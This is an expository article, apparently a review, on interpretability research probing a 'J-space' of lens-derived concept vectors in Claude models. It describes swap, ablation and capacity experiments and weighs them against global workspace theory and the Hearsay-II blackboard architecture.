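The J-space consists of all positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically up to 25. It is not a subspace like the ones that attention heads use. The J-lens vectors of the middle layers together span most of the stream, but the J-space is small because only a few of them are strongly active at once. About 25 are active at a typical token, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the stream's variance. The workspace claim therefore concerns a small part of the stream's contents, and only in the layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model.

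### Swapping a spider for an ant

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model. In one, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector in the stream with the same amount of the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps made the expected new answer the model's top prediction for 70 per cent of 50 such questions. The method doesn't guarantee this result, because it defines the "spider" vector by its effect on saying "spider", not "8".

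To test whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues also derived concept vectors without the lens and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately in two tasks. In the reporting task, the model had to name something it had been told to think of. In the reasoning task, it answered 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider.

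| What the researchers swapped | Reporting: new item in top 5 | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept's variance in the reporting task and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning task. The last row suggests that much of the remainder's effect comes from later layers using it to write the concept back into the J-space. The reporting result is less surprising than the reasoning result, since the lens picks out directions that affect the model's output.

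A workspace should also make the same content available to many processes. The researchers therefore swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and tried similar swaps with months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when the swap was made at double strength. The success rate was high for countries and low for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the J-lens finds the wrong directions for them. Broadcasting evidently works for some concepts, but the overall success rates are well below what we would expect if every process could read the same format.

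Other tasks hardly used the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text is positive. Much of the communication between layers must therefore happen outside the supposed workspace, which is compatible with private channels between particular heads.

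### Does the workspace have the right structure?

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Part of this difference follows from how they chose the vectors. A J-lens vector points in a direction that the final output is sensitive to, and some of that sensitivity comes from the next MLP layer. One would expect such directions to have stronger effects than random ones, whether or not the model has a workspace.

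The evidence from attention heads is more persuasive. The researchers used the weights to find the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that best copy J-lens vectors from token to token. They then planted a concept in the model's residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Disabling those heads cut the rate at which the model named the concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The damage was fairly specific, since the model's top prediction on ordinary text changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

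Capacity is harder to interpret. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared among the top 25 J-lens readings at any point, counting all the workspace layers together. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 words in the family appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a representation of the category "animal". If so, 25 active vectors can represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas.

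Global workspace theory also predicts that the brain settles suddenly on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers the stream reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it lay close to one country or the other. Hearsay-II, by contrast, kept both "Reddy" and "any" for many steps. However, the blends were artificial, and the lens sometimes shows several candidates at once. For example, when the model silently counted the characters in a line, "forty" appeared together with 39, 41 and 43.

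Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the full architecture the theory describes. They found no clearly separate specialist processors, and the broadcasting happens in a single pass through the layers, without the brain's feedback loops. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

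Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the model that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that their commentary followed several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the report changed during that time, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably made the experiments a better test of the theory, but it also means their commentary is not a fully independent check. Replications by groups not involved in the original study would be stronger evidence.

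The J-space resembles a blackboard more closely than the whole stream does in one way, because its contents come with readable labels. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top in successive layers. Each looks like an intermediate hypothesis that later layers build on, and a separate experiment that replaced activations at those depths confirmed the order. But the labels come from the researchers' lens, whereas Hearsay-II's modules used the blackboard's labels to decide what to do next.
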